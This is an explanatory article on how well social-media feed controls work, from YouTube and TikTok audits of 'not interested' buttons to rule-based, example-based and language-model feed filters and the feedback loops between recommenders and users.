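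Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) reports on a trial that ran from December 2021 to June 2022. Of the 22,722 volunteers, only 6,147 rejected any videos, about five each on average. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the recommendations that followed it, and 24 research assistants judged about 44,000 of these pairs. They called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%.

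The assistants judged many pairs that a model had picked as likely matches, so these percentages are better for comparing the buttons than for estimating how often bad recommendations appear. To estimate that, Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* used the model to judge all 163 million pairs it could analyse. In the group with the dummy button, about 2.3% of pairs were bad. If the same reductions applied to all pairs, every 1,000 would include 23 bad ones with no feedback, 20 after "not interested" and 13 after "don't recommend channel".

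The channel button has the most specific purpose, which is to stop recommendations from one channel, but it didn't always work. Videos from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% of later recommendations to 0.1%. Some volunteers may have gone back to a channel they had blocked, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every remaining recommendation.

### A test with automated accounts

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got very different results from the same buttons in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They ran a sock puppet audit, in which automated accounts act as users and researchers record what the platform shows them. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then made 40 attempts to get rid of the topic, all by the same method. An account using "not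 interested", for example, loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first video from a channel on its topic, and refreshed the page. If it found no such video, it only refreshed.

The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations before and after, using five accounts for each method and topic, so each count is out of 50. In the accounts that used "not interested", homepage videos on the topic fell from 9 to 0 for the alt-right, 21 to 1 for antitheism, 14 to 5 for the political left and 13 to 1 for the political right, an average reduction of 88%. Refreshing the page alone made no significant difference.

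| Signal | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Reduction in the topic on the homepage (Liu, Wu and Resnick) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

None of the methods made a significant difference to the recommendations beside a playing video. Accounts that used "not interested" saw only 9% less of the topic there. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers always loaded the same video, which was on the topic. An earlier audit by Tomlein and colleagues did find a reduction there, but its accounts had switched from a video promoting a conspiracy theory to one debunking it. The video that is playing therefore seems to affect these recommendations more than anything the user did before, so someone who keeps opening videos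 on a topic can expect to see more of them alongside, whichever buttons they have pressed.

### How 11% and 88% can both be right

The most important difference is probably how many times the button was pressed on one topic. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, possibly on five different subjects, while an automated account could press the button up to 40 times on a single topic. Suppose each press prevents 11% of the similar recommendations that remain. After 18 presses, about 12% would be left (0.89¹⁸), a reduction of 88%. The effects of real presses may not compound this way, but a button with a weak effect can still remove most recommendations on a topic if someone presses it often enough.

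Repetition also makes the signal less ambiguous. One volunteer rejected a video about twist endings in horror films, and Mozilla counted a later recommendation from the same channel, about frightening opening scenes, as bad. But the volunteer might have disliked horror, lists, spoilers or the presenter. A single press doesn't show which, and Mozilla's assistants had to guess too. Twenty presses on videos from different channels make it easier to infer what the videos have in common. Liu, Wu and Resnick also knew what each account was trying to remove, because they had chosen the topic.

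The volunteers kept using YouTube as usual. They could watch more videos like the ones they had rejected, which would weaken the effect of pressing the button. Even volunteers whose "Stop Recommending" button was a dummy could use YouTube's own buttons, which would make the groups more alike. The automated accounts that used "not interested" watched nothing during that phase, so they sent no conflicting signals.

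Mozilla combined recommendations from the homepage with those in the sidebar beside playing videos, where it also found the buttons less effective. This explains only part of the gap. If "not interested" removes 88% of a topic from the homepage and 9% from the sidebar, an even mix of the two gives a reduction of about 48%. For the reduction to be as low as 11%, more than 97% of the mix would have to come from the sidebar.

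The delay before measurement seems less important. The automated accounts checked their recommendations straight after the last press, whereas Mozilla followed its volunteers for months. But Mozilla found the buttons about as effective more than four weeks after a press as in the first week.

Persistence may also explain why the two studies rank the buttons differently. Blocking a channel definitely does something after one press, which suits a volunteer who is tired of one presenter. An account trying to clear a whole topic has to block one channel at a time, and videos from other channels replace the blocked ones. In the automated test, blocked channels supplied at most 2% of the final homepage recommendations, and almost all the remaining videos on the topic came from channels the accounts had not blocked. "Not interested" reduced videos from both kinds of channel.

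### YouTube's reply

YouTube objected that Mozilla had tested for an effect the company never intended. In Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez said that "our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. In The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, she said that viewers can ask to avoid particular videos or channels but not entire topics or speakers, and that Mozilla's definition of "similar" ignored this. She also said that the volunteers were not representative of YouTube's users, who are generally satisfied with their recommendations according to the company's own surveys.

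The objection about similarity is fair. Mozilla acknowledges that one press of the button doesn't have to suppress every later video on a topic. But the objection doesn't explain why people who blocked a channel still got some videos from it. The surveys are weak evidence too, because people can be satisfied with their recommendations without having any control over them.

Liu, Wu and Resnick found that repeatedly pressing "not interested" could remove most of a topic from the YouTube homepage. But YouTube had no control designed for avoiding a topic, and users had little reason to expect that repeated presses would work, so they might easily have given up after two or three.

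Liu, Wu and Resnick share the concern about echo chambers, which is most persuasive for politics. But someone trying to stop gambling would probably lose little if YouTube let them remove betting videos.

### Skipping compared with pressing the button

Many people never press a button and instead avoid what they don't want. Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* surveyed 2,757 people who had installed its extension, and 224 responses mentioned avoiding or ignoring certain videos to influence later recommendations. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with pressing "Not interested" on TikTok.

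They needed accounts with identical histories, so they developed a way to clone an account. They recorded the data that the TikTok app sent while one account watched and skipped videos. They then altered the data to make it appear to come from new accounts, and sent it to TikTok's servers. In a trial, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and considerably more than accounts with no history.

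The first comparison used six clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. Each clone went through 200 more videos. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not interested".

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Share of the feed about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

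Compared with continuing to watch, skipping cooking videos almost halved their share of the feed, and using "Not interested" reduced it by 84%, which left the feed statistically indistinguishable from one with no history of watching cooking videos. The reduction on YouTube's homepage was similar, at 88%, so the button worked well on both platforms for an account that used it persistently and had no other interests.

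Kaplan and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, with five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs. In the other five, skipping was about as effective. Skipping also takes less effort, since users can only reach the button through the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video.

In this experiment, the accounts watched each unwanted video before marking it "Not interested". Their feeds still moved away from the topic, so the button had more effect than the watching. This matters because people do watch things they don't want more of. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses KuaiRand, a dataset from a Chinese video app, and finds that users sometimes flagged videos as unwanted even after watching them for a long time.

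### Whether rejected topics come back

Roughly one in 20 of the people Mozilla surveyed who had used YouTube's controls said that their recommendations improved at first but that unwanted videos then "crept" back. Mozilla also published the history of one volunteer who had watched a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough and then removed it from their watch history. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with similar titles, such as one about a man who drank glow sticks. It recommended the original video again within about two months.

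These accounts don't show whether the button's effect wore off or the person's own viewing revived the topic. Mozilla found no significant weakening in the buttons' effect over time, which makes the first explanation less likely. Some people in the survey blamed themselves for clicking on a sensational video by accident. To avoid this problem, others watched certain videos in a private browser window or created a separate account for them. One person logged out of YouTube to watch Super Bowl adverts and then logged back in.

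Kaplan and colleagues tested the second explanation directly. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, an account either kept rejecting it for another 200 or started watching it again. They counted the topic as having returned if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos about it than the one that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not interested" |
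|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |
| Total | 11 of 15 runs | 5 of 15 runs |

Pressing "Not interested" therefore gave more lasting protection than skipping, but renewed watching could still override it. The totals probably understate how often the topic returned, because the researchers used a strict test. If the account that kept rejecting the topic saw 10 videos about it, the other account could see 20 without that counting as a return.

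The differences between topics are less certain. After skipping, cooking returned in all five runs and betting in only two, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six if both topics were equally likely to return. The difference may also have nothing to do with how TikTok treats gambling, because an account can only resume watching videos that TikTok shows it. Cooking made up 8.5% of the feed for accounts that had shown no interest in it, while betting made up 1.5%, so an account that had driven out both would see far fewer betting videos than cooking videos. This one-sided feedback helps a user who wants a topic to stay away, but it would work against someone who had rejected the topic by mistake.

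A return is not necessarily an error, since the user may have changed their mind. Whether the filter should respond depends on why they started watching again and how long a correction ought to last. Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that people finish videos out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether something is true. Kaplan and colleagues used automated accounts, which had no reasons for watching, so their experiment measures how TikTok responds to renewed watching but not how often real users would want that response.

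Real users also differ from these accounts because they have several interests, follow and like things, and may find a new topic to replace the one they reject. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't claim that real users would see reductions of the same size, or that topics would return as often.

### How many people know about the buttons

Liu, Wu and Resnick estimated that 44% of adult YouTube users in the US did not know about the "Not interested" button, give or take about seven percentage points. They surveyed 300 users, showing them screenshots so that they didn't need to recognise the buttons by name. They excluded people who failed attention checks and weighted the answers by age and gender to represent adult users in the US.

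| Button | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The usage figures cover only people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come only from people who had used it. If people with unwanted recommendations are as likely as anyone else to know about "Not interested", about 46% of them have used it (83% of 56%). The best-known button, "Dislike", had the lowest rating and was among the less effective in both YouTube audits.

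People rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", as Mozilla's results would predict. Its effect is also easier to check, because users can notice that a channel has gone but can't easily tell a lasting drop in a topic from day-to-day variation. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to platforms, found that participants used "Not interested" more than any other explicit signal, but some thought that platforms responded slowly or not at all. One suspected a platform of slightly reducing the unwanted content to see whether they would notice. In the Mozilla survey, 39% of people who had used YouTube's controls saw no change and 28% saw one. These people had chosen to install a tool for reporting bad recommendations, so they were probably more dissatisfied than most users.

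Making a button easier to find increases its use. Among Mozilla's volunteers who gave feedback no more than 50 times, those with the "Stop Recommending" button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for those without it. The button took one click, while YouTube's own controls took at least two. There was no sign that the extra button made people watch fewer videos.

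### What remains untested

All three audits measured how well the buttons removed unwanted videos, but none counted how many wanted videos also disappeared. Someone who marks 40 betting videos "Not interested" might also lose match reports, and would notice only that the betting videos had gone. The audits therefore show that the buttons can reduce wrongly shown items, but not whether they increase misses. The buttons also don't help users recover anything the filter has already hidden.

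The evidence about YouTube is also more than four years old, and platforms have since added other controls. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets people adjust topics across several parts of the app. TikTok has a "Manage Topics" page, keyword filters and an option to refresh the feed. Kaplan and colleagues tested none of these. In October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that accept written instructions. According to Trattner, Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, but that Facebook combines the instructions with the signals it already uses.

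No one seems to have published an independent audit of these newer controls on Facebook or Instagram. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook and identified nine common types. Moy concluded that there is "little understanding" of how these tools change what people see, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026).

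Cloned accounts would be a good way to test this. Researchers could give several clones the same topic setting or keyword filter, then have some watch the rejected topic and others ignore it. If they also gave each clone a second interest, they could count how many videos about it disappeared along with those the setting was meant to remove.

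## Telling the filter what you want in rules, examples or plain language

A "not interested" button records that someone rejected a video but not why. People can be more specific if they write rules, label a set of examples or describe what they want to a language model. In experiments, people got a useful filter fastest by describing what they wanted in plain language, but they found all three kinds of filter hard to correct later.

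### One request in three forms

Suppose a social media user asks a filter for "less disaster video, but keep my local newspaper". "Less" could mean half as much or almost none, and "keep" could cover the newspaper's own disaster videos or only its other posts.

As a rule, the request might become:

*Hide a post if it contains a video and its text includes "flood", "earthquake", "wildfire" or "explosion", unless the local newspaper posted it.*

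The filter applies this rule literally, so the user can always find out why a post disappeared. But it hides a video about a flood of job applications and shows one of a bridge collapse captioned "I can't believe this". If a neighbour uploads the newspaper's report on a local flood, the exception doesn't apply, because the neighbour posted it rather than the newspaper. The rule also hides matching posts completely, so a user who only wants to see fewer disaster videos would need a weight, which lowers the score of matching posts without hiding them.

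With examples, the user marks posts "hide" or "keep", and a classifier learns which features separate the two groups. The user doesn't have to define a disaster, but the labels don't contain the reason for each choice. If the user hides 20 disaster videos and keeps 20 articles on other subjects, the classifier could learn to hide disasters or to hide videos, because both rules fit the labels. It can learn the exception for the newspaper only from the newspaper's disaster videos that the user marked "keep", and if the newspaper posts one a month, there may be none to label.

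If the filter uses a language model, the user's sentence becomes part of the model's instructions, or prompt. The model can recognise landslides and bridge collapses as disasters without a list of words, but someone has to tell it which newspaper is local. It will interpret "less" and "keep" without guidance if the user doesn't define them. It might also treat a report on new flood defences as disaster content. The user can reword the sentence but can't be sure what the new wording will change.

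### How quickly people build a first version

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods with 37 people who had no programming experience, most of them undergraduates. Each participant first marked 100 YouTube comments about gun control "keep" or "remove", so that the researchers could test the participant's filters against their own decisions. Participants then spent 15 minutes building a filter with each method, in random order.

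All three methods gave participants some help. The rule editor suggested similar phrases and caught spelling variants. The labelling software had participants label the comments whose classification was least certain. The plain-language filter used GPT-4, and participants could add examples to their instructions.

These filters removed unwanted comments, so the researchers measured precision and recall for removals. Removal precision is the share of removed comments that the participant wanted to remove. Removal recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. After 15 minutes, the average differences in percentage points were:

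| Comparison | Removal precision | Removal recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language minus rules | −2.3 | +23.2 | +0.1 |
| Plain language minus examples | +7.4 | +20.5 | −0.3 |
| Rules minus examples | +9.7 | −2.7 | −0.4 |

Only three of these differences were statistically significant: the two large gains in recall from plain language and the gain in precision from rules over examples.

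The plain-language filters were almost exactly as accurate as the rules, so they made about as many mistakes, but the mix of mistakes was different. Participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments on average, so with recall 23 points higher, the plain-language filters removed about eight more unwanted comments. For accuracy to stay the same, they must also have removed about eight more comments that participants wanted to keep. Anyone who minds losing a comment they wanted more than seeing one they didn't would have been better off with the rules.

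Plain language was clearly faster. Participants using it took an average of five minutes to reach 95% of their best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They looked at 53 comments while building these filters, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for examples.

### Why later repairs are harder

After the first few minutes, the plain-language filters improved little. Their removal precision fell slightly and then levelled off, and the precision of the rules also fell before settling. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comments because they found it harder to narrow existing ones. The rules kept gaining recall, so they trailed plain language by 10.5 F1 points after fifteen minutes, down from 15.5 after five. The sessions were too short to show whether the rules would have caught up.

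Participants could see which phrase in a rule had caused a mistake, but they couldn't always fix it, because the same phrase might be harmless in one comment and offensive in another. When they labelled examples instead, they couldn't tell which label had caused a mistake. One participant worried that if all the labelled comments mentioned Texas, the software would learn to look for Texas.

The language model's mistakes often baffled participants. One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and the participant could only guess that the model had found something harmful in it. Another pasted an unwanted comment into the instructions as an example, and the filter still let it through. A third couldn't get the model to distinguish threats from other uses of "shoot" or "kill". Many participants ended up putting lists of forbidden words or batches of examples into their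 prompts, in effect using the rule and example methods within the plain-language one.

No method was a clear favourite. Participants found labelling examples easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't put it into words, and plain language easiest for broad preferences they could describe. They preferred rules for particular topics or events. One said a short list of words would be the best way to avoid news of a bombing that had affected them personally.

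Wang and colleagues recommend combining the methods. In the disaster request, a language model could determine what counts as a disaster, while a fixed rule exempts the newspaper so that the model can't misinterpret the exception.

Newer models probably follow instructions better than the version of GPT-4 in this experiment, which dates from 2023. But even a better model can't supply details the user never mentioned, or detect that the user's standards differ from the usual meaning of a word.

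### Asking questions before building the filter

A filter can ask the user for missing details before it starts. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 people in the US, a much larger sample than in the other experiments described here. Participants designed feeds of posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers create feeds.

Each participant first wrote a description of a feed they would like. Half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post. The other half wrote a second description after reading advice that covered similar points. Software built a feed from each description, and participants rated the top 20 posts in both of their feeds.

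One participant wanted to learn what was happening in "my community". The interviewer asked which city or region that meant, and the participant said northeast Ohio. The participant preferred the resulting feed because it had more local posts and fewer irrelevant weather alerts. A similar question would reveal which newspaper the user in the disaster example wants to keep.

| Second description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the original feed |
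|---|---|---|---|
| After an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| After written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The improvement in the posts themselves was modest. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in their original feeds, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

An interview can also collect too many preferences. Some participants found the new feed repetitive. One participant wanted posts about Star Wars and got more of them from the original description. Popowski and colleagues explain that additional preferences can dilute the main interest when few posts match it, and that the interviewer didn't know which posts were available. Participants judged only what the feeds showed them, so the experiment didn't measure how many relevant posts the longer descriptions excluded.

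The researchers also had to separate exclusions from ranking. When a single prompt handled both, posts that broke an exclusion could still score highly because they had other qualities the user wanted. Their software therefore checks relevance first and ranks only the posts that pass. Without this check, a calm, well-sourced video about a disaster might rank highly for someone who had asked to avoid disasters.

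### Guided repair

Popowski and colleagues tested only the first version of each feed. To help with later corrections, Wang and colleagues developed Promptimizer, which lets users choose what to fix while a language model rewrites the instructions. It works as follows:

1. The user describes what the filter should catch and labels 20 comments. The software runs the model five times on each candidate comment and prioritises those on which the runs disagree.
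2. The software drafts a prompt with an overall description, separate lists of what to catch and what to leave alone, and four examples.
3. When the filter makes mistakes, the user explains one of them or picks a group of similar ones.
4. The software suggests small changes to the lists, and the user chooses one.

In the laboratory experiment, 16 people used this method for three rounds of repairs. They also reviewed the results of an automatic method that rewrote the same starting prompt using only their original labels. Precision and recall here measure how well the filter caught matching comments.

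| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 71% | 51% |
| After guided repair | 72% | 60% |
| After automatic repair | 73% | 60% |

All 16 participants preferred guided repair, although it was no more accurate. They may have corrected the mistakes that mattered most to them, which a test of 100 equally weighted comments would not show. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a few memorable cases, or participants' own effort, may have made the results seem better.

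Ten YouTube creators then used a version of Promptimizer for three weeks to sort comments on their own videos. They made 41 filters, for purposes ranging from removing scams to finding ideas for new videos. Six of the ten were interested in using Promptimizer afterwards. The study had no comparison group. The filters worked poorly when a decision depended on something outside the comment. One creator wanted to remove comments that had nothing to do with the video, but the filter had no information about the video. A disaster filter that reads only captions would have the same problem.

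### When a filter hides too much

Over-generalisation happens when a filter extends a dislike of one thing to harmless related material. A person who asks for fewer disaster videos might also lose advice on flood insurance. Language models are prone to this because they connect related ideas, which also lets them recognise a landslide without a word list.

Seven of the 24 people who tried DiscomfortFilter, a tool Liu and colleagues built for Zhihu, noticed that it applied their rules too broadly. At the end of the week-long trial, each participant judged ten hidden posts and ten shown posts, all chosen at random. They considered 67 of the 240 hidden posts (28%) wrongly hidden and 32 of the 240 shown posts (13%) unwanted.

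From these figures, Liu and colleagues calculate a removal recall of 84%. But that calculation treats hidden and shown posts as equally common, when the tool hid only 124 of the 1,093 posts it processed for the average participant. At that rate of hiding, the tool correctly hid about 89 posts, wrongly hid 35 and let through 129 that the participant didn't want. Its removal recall was therefore about 41%, meaning it missed most of the unwanted posts.

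Its misses were at least easy to find. Someone who read ten of the posts it hid would find about three misses, whereas the mail filter in the first section hides 188 items for every miss. A filter that removes a few items from a feed is much easier to check than one that selects a few items from a very large number.

Users usually fix a rule that hides too much by adding an exception, but they can do so only after they notice the mistake. One participant asked not to see posts about relationships between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law. She then saw in the log of hidden posts that the tool had also removed material from a novel she liked, so she changed the rule to exempt fiction. Participants edited existing rules about 12 times each during the week, and seven of those edits came from conversations about the log.

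Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tried to prevent such mistakes. Their system, MAP-V, also examines images and splits the work into steps. One model turns the user's complaint into a rule. Another describes the image without being given the user's dislikes. A third decides whether to block the post and is instructed to use only facts in the text or image. If the user appeals, another step drafts an exception for them to approve.

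The researchers tested MAP-V on 473 deliberately confusing posts, 92 that it should block and 381 that it should not. They compared it with keyword filtering, with a text-only model that reproduced DiscomfortFilter's method, and with partial versions of MAP-V.

| Filter | Harmless posts blocked (of 381) | Unwanted posts let through (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 63 | 73 |
| Single judge, text only | 202 | 24 |
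| Single judge, text and images | 324 | 12 |
| Divided work, text only | 6 | 79 |
| Divided work, text and images (MAP-V) | 52 | 12 |

Adding images to the single judge made over-generalisation worse, since it gave the model more material to draw associations from. Dividing the work kept the benefit of the images and avoided most of the wrong blocks. Even so, 52 of MAP-V's 132 blocks (39%) were wrong, although an ordinary feed would contain fewer confusing posts. The correct answers are also uncertain, because two experts, not the users, decided which posts to block, and they initially disagreed on 100 of the 473.

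Zhang and colleagues report that 96% of blocks were correct in a seven-day trial with 19 people. They counted a block as correct if nobody appealed it, so the figure includes any mistake that users didn't notice or didn't bother to report. They say a random audit supported this measure. But when Liu and colleagues asked people to review a sample of posts hidden by the earlier tool, the reviewers judged that 28% had been hidden wrongly. MAP-V is probably more precise than that tool, but a lack of appeals doesn't show by how much.

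The appeals were still useful for finding faults, because one rule accounted for 43% of them. Correcting that rule could have prevented many mistakes.

### Checking what a change did

In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied how people combine different controls in a feed. Seven people took part in the first study and ten in the second. Two took part in both, so the results come from only 15 people, most of whom worked or studied in science or technology. Each session lasted little more than an hour.

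Pilot builds feeds from real Bluesky posts. In the first study, participants used filters for things they were certain about and weights for matters of degree. One participant avoided filters because they were "all or nothing". Because the disaster request is for "less", a weight suits it better than a filter.

The second study compared three versions. The simplest had only preference buttons on each post. The middle version added keyword and author filters, written requests and a list of stored preferences that users could edit. The fullest version added weights, rules that matched topics by meaning, explanations, counts of what each rule had done, and a history that let users undo changes. A language model turned written requests into suggested rules but did not rank posts, and each suggestion took effect only after the user approved it.

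Richer controls let people express reasons that buttons couldn't. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the simplest version recorded a dislike of art and design. Written requests also had limits in the middle version, which reduced a request for academic papers to the keyword "academic". Another participant emptied their feed by excluding a dietary term, but switching the rule to match by meaning brought the posts back.

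More controls didn't always mean more work, as four of the ten participants rated a simpler version more demanding than a richer one. Goyal and colleagues concluded that people's experience depended less on the number of controls than on whether they could check the result of a change and fix it. Eight participants trusted the simplest version to interpret their preferences, six trusted the middle one and nine the fullest. The middle version listed people's rules but didn't show what the rules had done. The fullest version showed one participant that a filter had matched nothing, and they said they would otherwise have started "piling on filters".

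Six participants found problems by reading the feed, and in every case a change had gone in the right direction but too far. One asked for more food posts and got a feed full of food. The fullest version also marked where it had hidden posts and reported what share of the available posts it was hiding.

Goyal and colleagues applied a stricter similarity test when users asked to exclude something than when they asked for more of it, because users can see when a request for more is too broad but not when an exclusion is. For the disaster request, the software should likewise need stronger evidence to hide a post than to move one up the feed.

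Building a feed this way still takes more effort than scrolling through one. Goyal and colleagues cite similar results for Bonsai, another Bluesky tool, which turns a written goal into a visible process for finding, filtering and ranking posts. Users valued seeing the process but found that Bonsai took more effort than their usual feeds.

### Cleaning up old preferences

Each correction adds to the filter's memory. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the later work of cleaning up stored preferences that no longer give the user what they want. For example, the user who wanted to keep their local newspaper might press "rarely show" on several of its posts about a council dispute. The filter could then contain one instruction to keep the newspaper and another to avoid local politics, and the user might not remember creating the second.

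One Pilot participant expected to spoil their own feed with quick reactions and then visit the list of preferences every couple of days to fix it. Another deleted bad entries before adding any new ones. Seven of the ten said they would use the buttons constantly but open the list only every week or two.

These were predictions after a single session, but the two week-long trials suggest that stored rules do build up quickly. DiscomfortFilter's users added about ten rules each, and three of the 24 complained that reviewing them all and deciding which to activate was tedious. MAP-V's 19 users created 746 rules, about 39 each, and more than half of them blocked two posts or fewer. A rule that rarely matches may still be worth keeping if it blocks something distressing, so software can't safely delete rules just because they are rarely used.

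Goyal and colleagues suggest that filters should record where each preference came from, how old it is and what effect it has had, so that software can flag contradictions and let temporary preferences expire. MAP-V already makes manual changes to the sliders in its user profile fade over time. Each update leaves a change with 65% of its previous strength, so about 12% remains after five updates. This suits a passing mood, but someone with a lasting preference would have to keep moving the slider back.

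### Written requests on Meta's platforms

Meta has brought written requests to a mass audience on Threads, its text-based social network. Users can type "Dear Algo" in a post, followed by what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the examples of asking for more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a television show the user hasn't caught up on.

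Threads users have to make the request in a public post, which could deter them from asking to avoid something sensitive, such as posts about an illness they have. Requests also last only three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That limits preference debt and works well for a basketball game, but someone who always wanted to see posts from their local newspaper would have to repeat the request about 120 times a year.

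Instagram's Your Algorithm lets people add or remove interest categories for Reels, Instagram's short videos, and look at sample videos for each category, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025). The samples let users check what a category means before they choose it. But a list of categories suits the disaster request poorly, because removing a topic doesn't create an exception for one newspaper.

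Facebook followed in October 2026. Bell (2026) reported in *Don't Like Your Facebook Feed?* that Meta wanted users to tell it what they would rather see, "within reason". Facebook combines these instructions with the signals it already uses, and according to PPC Land, Dear Algo works alongside Threads' existing recommendation system. A written request therefore influences the ranking but isn't a binding rule.

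There are many other signals. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes combining many predictions, some based on behaviour and some on surveys. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, adds that several models work together and that their input signals change frequently, so the same request could have a different effect a month later. Meta's *User Control* similarly describes the company's controls as a way for people to "inform" their experience.

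A user's past behaviour can outweigh their request. Suppose a platform gives a disaster video a score of 0.9, because the user has watched many of them, and a newspaper report on the council budget a score of 0.5. If the user's request takes 0.2 off the video's score and adds 0.1 to the report's, the video still ranks first, by 0.7 to 0.6. In Pilot, by contrast, a filter that excluded the video would remove it whatever its score.

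When the video appears, the user can't tell from the feed whether the model misinterpreted the request, gave it too little weight or had already let it expire. Rewording the request would help if the model had misinterpreted it, but not if the model had given it too little weight. If the request had expired, the user would only need to post it again.

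## How the filter and its user change each other over time

A user's requests and clicks change what the filter shows, and over months or years what it shows can change the user. Three feedback loops connect them. In runaway feedback, the filter shows more of a topic, the topic gets more clicks because it is shown more, and those clicks cause the filter to show even more of it. In an induced preference shift, the filter's selection changes what the user wants. In strategic behaviour, users click, skip or linger to influence the filter, so its interpretation of those actions is no longer accurate.

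### How exposure creates the clicks a filter learns from

Runaway feedback can happen even if the user's tastes never change. Suppose a user likes gardening and cycling equally and clicks on one in ten posts about either. By chance, the filter's first 100 posts include 60 about gardening and 40 about cycling, so the user clicks on six gardening posts and four cycling posts. A filter that only counts clicks will infer a preference for gardening, although the difference in clicks comes entirely from what it showed.

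What happens next depends on how strongly the filter responds. The ratio of gardening posts to cycling posts starts at 60/40, or 1.5, and the ratio of clicks is the same. If the filter raises this ratio to the power *a* in each round, then after *n* rounds it is 1.5 to the power *aⁿ*. The share of gardening posts changes as follows:

| Round | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
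| 1 | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 2 | 53% | 60% | 71% |
| 3 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 51% | 60% | 89% |

With a power of 1.5, gardening takes up 99% of the feed after two more rounds. With a power of 1, the filter leaves the imbalance unchanged. Powers above 1 are plausible for a ranked feed, because people mostly click near the top, and a small lead in the scores can put one topic there every time.

The user gets little warning that the filter's recall for cycling has fallen sharply, because its precision stays the same and they enjoy every gardening post as much as they would have enjoyed a cycling post.

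A filter could avoid the mistake by dividing clicks by exposure. Six clicks on 60 posts and four on 40 are both 10%, which correctly suggests equal interest. But once the filter stops showing cycling posts, it can't calculate a new click rate for them.

### What happens when a filter retrains on its own effects

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop in communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. In each round, every user picked one item, based on how much they expected to like it and where it was in their list. An item in tenth place counted for 16% as much as it would have in first place. A user would therefore pick an item worth 0.2 to them in first place over one worth 1.0 in tenth place, and the recommender would record the pick as a preference.

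The researchers compared four common types of recommender with an ideal one based on everyone's true preferences. They paired similar users and measured how much their choices overlapped. If two people pick ten items each and five are the same, they have picked 15 different items between them, so the overlap is 5 out of 15, or 33%.

When a recommender trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have been with an ideal one, but the effect faded. When it retrained every round on behaviour it had influenced, users kept becoming more alike without getting items they valued more. Those who became most like their nearest neighbour tended to get the least value. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to account for the recommender's influence made users less alike and gave them more of what they valued.

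These simulations measured whether different people's choices converge, while the gardening example is about one person's feed narrowing. Nobody can detect convergence by looking only at their own feed.

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed TikTok histories that users had donated, covering more than 2.65 million videos. On any one day, people spent much of their time on a few topics, but those topics changed often. Feeds also became more individual over time and did not converge on trending videos. These findings don't suggest that feeds simply keep narrowing.

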